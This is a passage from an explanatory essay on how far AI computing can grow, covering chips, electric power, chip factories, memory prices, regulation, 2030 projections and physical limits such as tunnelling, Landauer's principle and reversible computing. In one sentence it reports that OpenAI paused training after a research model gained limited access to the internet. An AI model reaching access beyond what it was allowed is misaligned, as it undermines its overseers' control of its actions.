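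They can make up for this by using more chips at once. In 2025 a leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year through added chips alone, while total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over five years.

A company would reach a limit before that, because it also needs chips for research and for its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, worldwide investment would have to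 more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030.

### Electric power

In mid-2026 AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State at its peak, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. The largest single site passed that mark in the autumn of 2026. Here are some of the record holders since 2024, with the next ones that companies have planned, from Epoch AI's data:

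| Date | Largest AI data centre | Power for computing equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

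Epoch AI found that the record has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, but the plans from October 2026 onwards imply a doubling time of about 17 months. If the record kept doubling about every ten months, the largest site of May 2028 would draw 3.8 gigawatts. Companies may have undisclosed plans, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so little time is left to start one for 2028.

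AI as a whole can keep its pace even if the largest site grows more slowly, because developers can spread a training run over several sites connected by optical fibre. They may have to do so anyway, since Ostrovsky expects the largest runs could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and the largest American power plant generates about 7.

The immediate bottleneck is the wait for a grid connection. Many companies avoid it by burning natural gas in their own turbines, as xAI did for Colossus. The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because operators build it for the few hours when demand peaks. If data centres cut back during those hours, giving up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Nobody does this on a large scale yet, because interrupting training this way is technically difficult.

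Companies can also afford expensive electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Doubling the price of power would add only a few percent to the total cost over the life of the chips. Ostrovsky therefore thinks American power supply will probably keep up, although AI data centres there could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. An earlier forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, reported by Modern Power Systems, put the demand from AI data centres in 2030 at a little over 50 gigawatts.

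Power is more likely to delay particular sites than to stop the growth before 2030, but the yearly doubling cannot go on for long after that. In one scenario that Our World in Data describes, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for half of that. Six more doublings would bring AI's share to nearly 100%.

### Chip factories

AI developers have so far got more chips mainly by taking over existing factory capacity. In a discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, and that production of AI chips was growing 1.65-fold a year. If TSMC's capacity stayed the same, AI would use all of it after about five or six years, around 2030. Phones and ordinary computers need those factories too, so shortages should start earlier.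 Another commenter expected them around 2028.

It could come even sooner. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI.

Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory stacks on a shared base, can limit production before factories reach full capacity. The first commenter thought that packaging and memory, rather than the factories that make the processors, determined how fast AI could take over spare capacity.

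Once the spare capacity is gone, growth depends on new equipment and new buildings. The most important equipment is the lithography machine, which uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Most come from one Dutch company, ASML, and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI expects upgrading an existing factory to take about two years, including delivery, installation and testing. A new factory takes four or five years, so one that TSMC decided on today would reach full production in 2030 or 2031. Nearly all the AI chips of this decade will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

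Lower prices could help for a while. Nvidia earns very high profit margins, and if competition removed them, a data centre with its chips would cost 30–60% less. This saving can happen only once, and even a 60% cut equals less than three years of progress if computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year.

### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce before processors did. Besides its parameters, a language model has to store intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how much text Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran one large open model. They could have written 20 billion tokens per second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, a length typical of agents working on long tasks.

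The move from chatbots to agents greatly increased the demand for memory. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM in AI chips, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all DRAM. They make high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory from the same supply of silicon wafers, so making more of one leaves fewer wafers for the other. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte that goes into an AI chip removes about three from the supply for phones and computers.

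As a result, memory prices have risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory is a larger part of their cost. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027.

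AI companies can outbid phone makers, so the shortage has hurt other customers more than AI. But AI already takes half of capacity, so it can double its share only once more, and further growth has to come from new factories or denser memory. Memory factories need much the same buildings and machines as processor factories, so they probably take about as long, two years for an upgrade and four to five for a new plant. New plants started when prices jumped in late 2025 would then reach full output around 2030. The three suppliers may also be in no hurry to expand. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies sees them as having unprecedented power over prices.

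AI developers are currently limited more by a shortage of hardware than by a lack of customers, because demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

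### Limits that people choose

Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change of mood among investors as two of the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend before 2030. A deliberate limit such as regulation differs from the other limits because nobody can calculate when it would take effect.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. Breaks this short hardly affect the growth of computing. Eleven days is about 7% of the time training compute takes to double, and factories kept shipping chips throughout. A pause of a year or more would affect growth more, because investors would have less reason to pay for the next data centres.

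In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Even if companies agreed on a better measure, a limit on ability would still let them buy more chips to run more copies of permitted models.

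The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing the development of advanced AI. It has not passed, but if it did, it would cover most of the world's AI hardware. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Most chip factories are in Asia, though, and could keep supplying other countries.

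### Projections to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered constraints from power, chip production, data and latency (the time signals need to travel between chips). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

So far this forecast has held up well. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has grown about 3.7-fold a year, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 1.5 million now. If a developer used the whole site for nine months at 40% of its peak speed, a common rate in practice, the training run would total about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The forecast is about 14 times that, or a little under four doublings, so growth could slow to one doubling a year and still reach it in the four years left.

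People who expect a slowdown before 2030 mostly cite financial limits. If the trend used in *Slowdown After 2028* continued, the leading training system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which nobody would pay unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. In the forecasts that Vanguard collects, the hyperscalers' investment levels off at just over $1 trillion a year from 2027.

The following rough calculation estimates how such a plateau would affect the world's computing power, starting from the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025. It assumes that spending on AI chips rises and falls with the hyperscalers' investment, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and that nobody retires old chips.

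| Year | Hyperscalers' investment | AI chips at year's end, in million H100-equivalents | Growth during the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 | 3× |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 55 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 124 | 2.3× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 230 | 1.9× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 365 | 1.6× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 570 | 1.6× |

The doubling time lengthens from about eight months in 2026 to about 18 months in 2030. Capacity still rises almost 30-fold in five years, because the industry adds a trillion dollars' worth of equipment every year to a stock that started much smaller.

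These forecasts may well be too low. Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose by half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, as The Next Web noted. Bolder forecasts have done better. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 40-fold, from about 500,000 H100-equivalents to 20 million by December 2027. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and was on course to quadruple that in 2026. It would then need to roughly triple its computing power in 2027 to match the projection.

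Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the main trends, including fivefold yearly growth in training compute, "appear set to continue through 2030". Its researchers have also argued that the leading companies cannot sustain their growth beyond the next few years. The two views are partly compatible because training runs can take a larger share of the world's chips for a while. By about 2030, that share will be hard to raise further, runs will have stopped getting longer, and factories will have little spare capacity left for AI. After that, training compute can hardly grow faster than the total supply of chips.

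A financial crash could bring the slowdown forward. The essay *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it appeared, or as little as a third of that if an AI bubble bursts. Developers would need about eight months to make up a factor of three at today's pace, but more than two years at the 2030 pace in the table.

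## Limits from device size, heat and energy supply

Once AI uses all the spare capacity in existing chip factories, its computing power can grow only through new factories and better chips. A better chip needs smaller parts, more layers or less energy per operation, and physics limits all three. The energy supply also limits how many chips can run.

### How small a transistor can get

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier to the flow of electrons. When the barrier is high, the switch is off. But electrons can also get through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, a quantum effect called tunnelling. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, gives the probability as

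exp(−2a√(2mE) ÷ ħ)

where a is the width of the barrier, E its height, m the mass of the particle and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For an electron and a barrier of one electronvolt, a typical energy in electronics, the chance is 1 in 800 million if the barrier is two nanometres wide and 1 in 28,000 if it is one nanometre wide. Tunnelling hardly matters to a designer who shrinks a barrier from 20 nanometres to 10, but it can ruin a device that goes from two to one.

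Kumar puts the smallest possible device that uses electrons at about 1.5 nanometres. Heat would be a problem well before devices became that small. If such devices covered a chip and switched as fast as quantum mechanics allows, they would release 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface. An H100 chip releases about 86 watts per square centimetre.

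Today's transistors are much larger than the names of the technology nodes suggest. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each takes up a square about 100 nanometres on a side (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). At the "3-nanometre" node, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart, and in the industry's roadmap this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise by 60% in about 15 years. Atomic size would permit further shrinking, since estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres.

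The thinnest part of a transistor is the insulating layer under its gate. According to Markov, when this layer is only a few atoms thick, a few missing atoms can change how the transistor behaves, and no two transistors are quite alike. Manufacturers partly solved this problem by wrapping the gate around a raised fin of silicon, which allows a thicker insulating layer and controls the current better. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, 80 billion older, flat transistors would leak about 520 watts when idle, compared with about a hundredth of a watt for the same number with fins.

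Wires have improved much less than transistors. A thinner wire has more resistance, and a thicker one has more capacitance with its neighbours, so a wire can be fast or take up little space, but not both. Capacitance has stayed at about two picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and a chip has to charge that capacitance whenever it sends a signal. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, four times the energy used by the circuits for a 16-bit operation. Smaller transistors therefore save little energy unless the wires between them also get shorter.

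### How long a stored bit survives

A memory cell has two stable states with an energy barrier between them. Heat constantly jostles the cell, and now and then a jolt is strong enough to push it over the barrier and flip the bit. At temperature T, the chance that any one jolt has at least the energy E is about exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. If a jolt comes every τ₀ seconds, the bit lasts on average

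lifetime ≈ τ₀ × exp(E/kT)

Ten years is about 3.2 × 10^8 seconds. With a jolt every nanosecond, the cell has to withstand 3.2 × 10^17 of them, and the natural logarithm of that number is 40. The barrier must therefore be about 40 kT high, which at room temperature is 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, or about one electronvolt. The lifetime is extremely sensitive to the barrier:

| Barrier | Average lifetime of a bit |
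| --- | --- |
| 10 kT | 22 microseconds |
| 20 kT | half a second |
| 30 kT | 3 hours |
| 40 kT | 7.5 years |
| 50 kT | 160,000 years |
| 60 kT | 3.6 billion years |

A large memory needs a higher barrier than a single bit. With a barrier of 40 kT, thousands of the 640 billion bits in an H100's memory would flip every second. Reducing this to one flip in ten years across the whole memory requires raising the barrier by kT times the natural logarithm of the number of bits, or about 27 kT, to about 67 kT. Error-correcting codes can make part of this increase unnecessary.

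A hard disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains, and the barrier is proportional to the volume of a grain. If a grain has a barrier of 40 kT, halving its volume cuts the time it holds its magnetisation from years to half a second. Engineers can switch to a material that is harder to magnetise, but then the disk's write head can't flip the bit unless a laser heats the spot first. This is one reason why improvement in disks slowed.

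Electrons can also tunnel out of flash memory, which stores them behind an insulating barrier. By Kumar's formula, if an electron strikes a one-electronvolt barrier once per nanosecond, the barrier must be about four nanometres wide to hold it for ten years. Real electrons strike more often, so the barrier must be somewhat wider.

### The charge in a DRAM cell

DRAM uses far more energy per bit than the thermal limit requires. Ho and colleagues give 10 femtojoules for storing one bit, about 60,000 times the 40 kT barrier. A 20-femtofarad capacitor charged to one volt stores this much energy and holds about 125,000 electrons.

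A cell needs this much charge because the chip has to detect it. To read a bit, the chip connects the cell's capacitor to a long wire that many other cells share, and the charge spreads over both. If the wire starts at half the supply voltage V, its voltage changes by

(V/2) × C ÷ (C + W)

where C is the capacitance of the cell and W that of the wire. If the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell, the voltage changes by a tenth of a volt. Shrink the capacitor to a tenth and the signal drops to about 12 millivolts, which is hard to tell apart from noise and from differences between the amplifiers that read it.

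The charge in a DRAM cell also leaks through the cell's transistor, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second, and a smaller charge runs out sooner. For decades manufacturers kept the capacitance up by making capacitors taller and narrower. These thin columns are hard to etch and topple easily, which helps explain why the capacity of a DRAM chip now takes more than five years to double.

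### Stacked chips and DNA

Flash makers already add capacity by stacking cells instead of shrinking them. DeBenedictis (2026) points out in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that extra layers do not require proportionally more of the expensive steps that print patterns on the chip. Stacking suits flash well because idle cells use almost no power. In a processor, every layer produces heat, but the surface that releases it stays the same size. Ten layers that each produced as much heat as an H100 would release 860 watts per square centimetre.

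Stacked processors are improving, but slowly. In June 2026 IBM presented a "sub-1-nanometre" technology that stacks transistors vertically and fits almost 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the chip IBM presented in 2021 and has nearly twice the density, which amounts to about one doubling in five years. Lee also reports that IBM expects it could reach the market within five years. In July 2026, *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* (McEachran, 2026) reported that researchers had built a three-layer silicon chip that does not overheat.

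DNA could store far more. Heavier particles tunnel less easily, and atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so they stay in place at sizes where electrons would escape. Each unit of a DNA strand carries one of four bases, so it can hold two bits. One gram of single-stranded DNA contains about 1.8 × 10^21 units, enough for 3.6 × 10^21 bits, or about 450 exabytes. That is more than all the data the world had stored in 2007, and as much as the combined memory of nearly six billion H100s. DNA can also last a long time, since biologists have read sequences from mammoths that died more than a million years ago.

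In practice the density is lower, because a DNA archive needs many copies of each strand, plus labels and error correction. The main drawback is speed, since machines build strands chemically, one base at a time, and reading them takes hours. DNA could therefore replace tape for archives, but it is too slow for a chip that needs a byte within nanoseconds. Storing around one bit per atom could in principle be denser still.

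### The least heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information always produces some heat. The simplest derivation uses a box with a single gas particle in it. If the particle is in the left half, the box stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. To erase the bit, a piston pushes in from the right until the particle is in the left half, wherever it started. A single particle at temperature T in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work needed to halve the volume from V is

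∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The particle has the same energy at the end as at the beginning, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Frank explains why no cleverer machine can do better. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become the same state. If a machine sets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the difference between the two possible starting states must still exist somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. Storing one bit of disorder there takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

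Half a century passed before anyone could measure so little heat. In the first tests, a laser held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. The bead sat in one of two neighbouring hollows, which represented 0 and 1. The experimenters lowered the barrier between the hollows, tilted the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the heat produced fell as they ran this cycle more slowly, and levelled off at kT ln 2.

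Other groups have since confirmed the limit in different ways. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) used electric forces to steer a particle as if it sat between two hollows, which avoided the need to measure the tiny amounts of heat directly. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the test to small magnets, which are much closer to practical memory than a bead in water.

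Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, used a tiny mechanical device and also recorded how often the reset failed. Failures matter because a sloppy erasure can be cheaper. If it fails with probability p, the minimum heat is

kT × (ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

so a reset that fails one time in 20 needs only 71% of the full amount.

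Some experiments have erased bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy on average. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews cases in which one of the two states has more room than the other. Moving a particle into the larger space takes less energy than it would if the two spaces were equal. Writing the opposite value later means squeezing the particle back into the smaller space, and over many random bits the extra energy this takes cancels the saving.

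The energy per bit also falls with temperature. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a memory that stores a bit in the position of a whirlpool of current at 4.2 kelvin. The experiment could not run a proper erasure, but the researchers calculated that one would take less than ten times Landauer's limit at that temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) gives a figure of about five times the limit and a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

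Refrigeration cancels much of that advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. With the refrigerator's energy included, the device uses at least five times the Landauer limit at room temperature, and the million-fold advantage shrinks to about 14,000-fold. Real refrigerators need several times as much energy as perfect ones. Kumar proves that, in general, cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings cannot lower the total energy per bit.

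### How far present chips are from the limit

Most of the energy figures below come from Ho and colleagues. The Landauer limit is for room temperature.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Height of a 40 kT barrier | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 58 |
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
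| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million |
| Fetching one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

In 2002 Frank expected the energy of a transistor switch to reach the limit around 2035 if the trend at the time continued. To get there from Ho and colleagues' lowest figure for a gate, the energy would have to halve 15 times in the 12 years from 2023. At the recent pace of one halving every three years, 15 halvings would take 45 years.

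Chips of the present kind will probably never get there. Ho and colleagues estimated the best they could do by adding up the two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch per operation, with one wire each, and Q is the energy per switch. C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L its average length and V the voltage. The researchers gave each quantity a range:

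| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wires | a tenth of today's | the same as today's |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Even in the best case, a switch uses ten times as much energy as the Landauer limit, because a switch with a lower energy barrier would make too many errors. In theory, transistors could still work at 0.036 volts, but the difference between on and off would be too small for complex circuits.

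Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The circuitry needed to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as many as an H100 performs. The uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement is probably between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

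A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every three years, it will reach this limit about 23 years after the H100, around 2045. Using either end of the range moves this date by only about seven years.

Such a limit would also set a minimum price for computing, because chip owners have to pay for electricity however cheap chips become. Electricity is still a minor expense. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and its electricity over five years costs about $3,000. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 5 × 10^26 operations that trained Grok 4 would take about $10 million of electricity at an H100's peak efficiency and about $50,000 at Ho and colleagues' limit.

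The estimate covers only conventional silicon chips. It leaves out optical connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that calculate inside their memory and, most importantly, reversible computing.

### Computing without erasing

Only erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, erases nothing, since the input can be worked out from the output. Adding 2 and 2 does erase information, because 1 and 3 also add up to 4. A machine could avoid erasing information by recording every step, but the records would soon fill its memory, and Landauer gave up on the idea for that reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

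In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, found a way to get rid of the records without erasing them. The machine runs the calculation forwards, keeping its records, then copies the answer into empty memory and runs the calculation backwards. Each backward step undoes one record, until only the input and the answer remain. This takes twice as many steps and enough memory to hold all the records at once.

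In 1989 Bennett showed how a calculation can use less memory by taking more time. Suppose a long calculation has 1,024 stages. The machine runs to the halfway point and saves the result, continues to the end, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the halfway result. It divides each half in the same way, then each quarter, and so on down to single stages. This takes 3^10 = 59,049 stages of work, about 58 times as many as the ordinary calculation, but the machine never has to hold more than 11 saved results at once. Other ways of dividing the calculation use less time and more memory.

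A reversible program saves nothing on an ordinary chip, because ordinary circuits waste energy whether or not they lose information. When a circuit suddenly connects a capacitor C to a voltage V, half of the energy that flows, CV²/2, turns to heat in the wires. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, through wires of resistance R, the heat is only

CV² × RC ÷ t

Switching over a time t of 20 times RC produces a tenth of the heat of sudden switching, and the circuit can later return most of the stored energy to the power supply. This technique, called adiabatic switching, also requires reversible logic, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, because the charge can flow back out only if the circuit can undo the step that put it there.

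Adiabatic chips are slow, but using more of them can make up for the lost speed. Halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation, so the chip needs a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip with half the electricity. This approach suits AI in particular, according to Quanta Magazine, because AI calculations often run in parallel on many processors. However, Ho and colleagues' figures for an H100 imply that, at present prices, the owner would spend another $30,000 on hardware to save $1,500 on electricity. The extra hardware would be worthwhile only if chips became much cheaper or power became scarce.

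Running a reversible circuit more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak all the time and a slower operation loses more energy to leakage. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and gates to carry the information that an ordinary circuit would throw away.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Frank and colleagues at MIT built several reversible chips in the 1990s, including a small processor. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but according to DeBenedictis none reached a commercially useful size.

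The most advanced recent chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank now works. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. According to Frank, it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers and reuses energy. The logic was simple. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that it consisted of adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row), and that a second chip would concentrate on logic.

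A 30% saving equals about half a doubling in efficiency, or a year and a half of ordinary progress. It matters as a demonstration, but it is far from what reversible chips would need to beat the Landauer limit. Vaire nevertheless writes that its team believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

DeBenedictis considers Vaire closer to a useful chip than anyone before it. He thinks earlier projects failed mainly because of the inductor, the coil that usually stores the recycled energy in a magnetic field between operations. Ordinary inductors lose too much of that energy, so he proposes superconducting ones that store it in the motion of electrons. One layer of these would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer and already works at 4 kelvin, but a chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

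Nobody has built a large reversible computer or proved that one must fail. For the next decade or two, Ho and colleagues' limit of about 200-fold is the safer basis for a forecast.

### Energy from sunlight

If chips stop improving, computing power can still grow by using more energy. In space at Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, equal to about 0.01% of that. If AI used 30 gigawatts, that would equal about one part in six million of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

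Collecting a large part of this sunlight would be difficult. A square metre of ground gets about 180 watts, averaged over day, night and weather, and a panel that converts a fifth of it supplies 36 watts. Panels on a tenth of the world's land would produce about 5 × 10^14 watts, about 27 times what humanity uses now.

All the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add little heat overall, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Nuclear reactors, or satellites that beam power down, would add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. An extra 2 × 10^15 watts would be about 3.9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about as much, and would warm the planet by roughly 3 °C.

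The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts. Capturing all of it would take a swarm of collectors surrounding the Sun. At Earth's distance they would have to cover 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, and at one kilogram per square metre they would weigh nearly as much as the planet Mercury. The collectors would also have to get rid of their heat. If they radiated it only outwards, their temperature would settle at about 120 °C, and erasing a bit would take a third more energy than at room temperature.

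### Adding up the room for growth

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, adds these limits together. It measures each one in orders of magnitude of growth from the level of early 2025:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips of the present kind | 2 | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
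| Chips near the Landauer limit | 6 in total | about 10 bits erased per 8-bit operation |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity up 100-fold, energy supply up 3,000-fold |
| Energy from the Sun | 9 more | a billion times the energy available on Earth |

The total is 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 with the Sun.

Davidson's starting point for chips still holds. He assumed 10^13 operations per joule, and the B200 does about half that many with 8-bit numbers. But his estimate that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of world electricity is out of date. World electricity use averages about 3.6 terawatts, so 30 gigawatts for AI would be about 0.8%, or three to eight times his figure. That increase uses up between half and one order of magnitude of the possible growth. About 10.3 orders of magnitude are left on Earth, or 19.3 if the Sun's energy output is included.

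The table shows how many years this growth would last at the recent growth rate of AI chip capacity, at the 1.6-fold yearly growth projected for 2030 if investment levels off, and at one doubling every two years.

| Room for growth | 3.3× a year | 1.6× a year | Doubling every 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, Davidson's figures (11) | 21 | 54 | 73 |
| Earth, from late 2026 (10.3) | 20 | 50 | 68 |
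| With the Sun, Davidson's figures (20) | 39 | 98 | 133 |
| With the Sun, from late 2026 (19.3) | 37 | 95 | 128 |

The correction changes little, as is usual with distant limits. A more serious problem is that chip efficiency and energy use on Earth would not reach their limits at the same time. For chips to become a million times more efficient in 21 years, their efficiency would have to double nearly every year, instead of every three years as it does now. If the current pace continues, energy use has to grow 2.6-fold a year to sustain 3.3-fold annual growth in computing. The energy on Earth would then run out after about ten years, in the late 2030s, before most of the possible improvement in chip efficiency had been made.

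Davidson's figure for energy on Earth, about 2 × 10^15 watts for AI, is also very generous. Supplying this much with ordinary solar panels would take more than a third of all land, and supplying it with nuclear power would cause the 3 °C of warming. Limiting AI to panels on a tenth of the land would lower the figure by about half an order of magnitude, or just over a year of growth at the fastest rate in the table. But nine more orders of magnitude would use only about half a percent of the Sun's output, and using all of it would add two more, or about four years.

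### Whether physical limits can block rapid growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether physical limits would prevent "explosive" economic growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, if AI could replace human workers. They grant that the limits must end growth eventually, but think the limits are so far away that they are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. They estimate that computers on Earth could perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 simulated workers at 10^23 operations a year each. That is more than ten million times the present population. If each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, there would still be room for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase.

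The estimate of 10^40 holds up fairly well. To reach it using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, computers would have to do about 2 × 10^15 operations per joule. That is within Ho and colleagues' estimate for silicon chips, at least with 4-bit numbers, so it does not depend on reversible computing or on reaching the Landauer limit. Even 1% of the sunlight would be enough for 10^15 workers.

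The limits could matter this century. If AI computing doubled every two years, it would reach the limits on Earth in the 2090s. At the recent pace, it would reach them in the 2040s. An economy that grew 30% a year and used energy in proportion would need 3,000 times today's supply after about 30 years. If such growth began in 2035, the economy would have to grow more slowly, become much more energy-efficient or move into space by the 2060s.

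This does not undermine Erdil and Besiroglu's main conclusion, because a limit reached after 30 years of explosive growth would not have prevented that growth. Slow industrial expansion is more likely to prevent it. World electricity supply has been growing by about 3% a year, and at that rate a 3,000-fold increase would take 270 years. Only an economy that was already growing explosively, perhaps because AI designed and built its own power plants and factories, could reach the physical limits on Earth this century.

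## Limits from quantum mechanics and gravity

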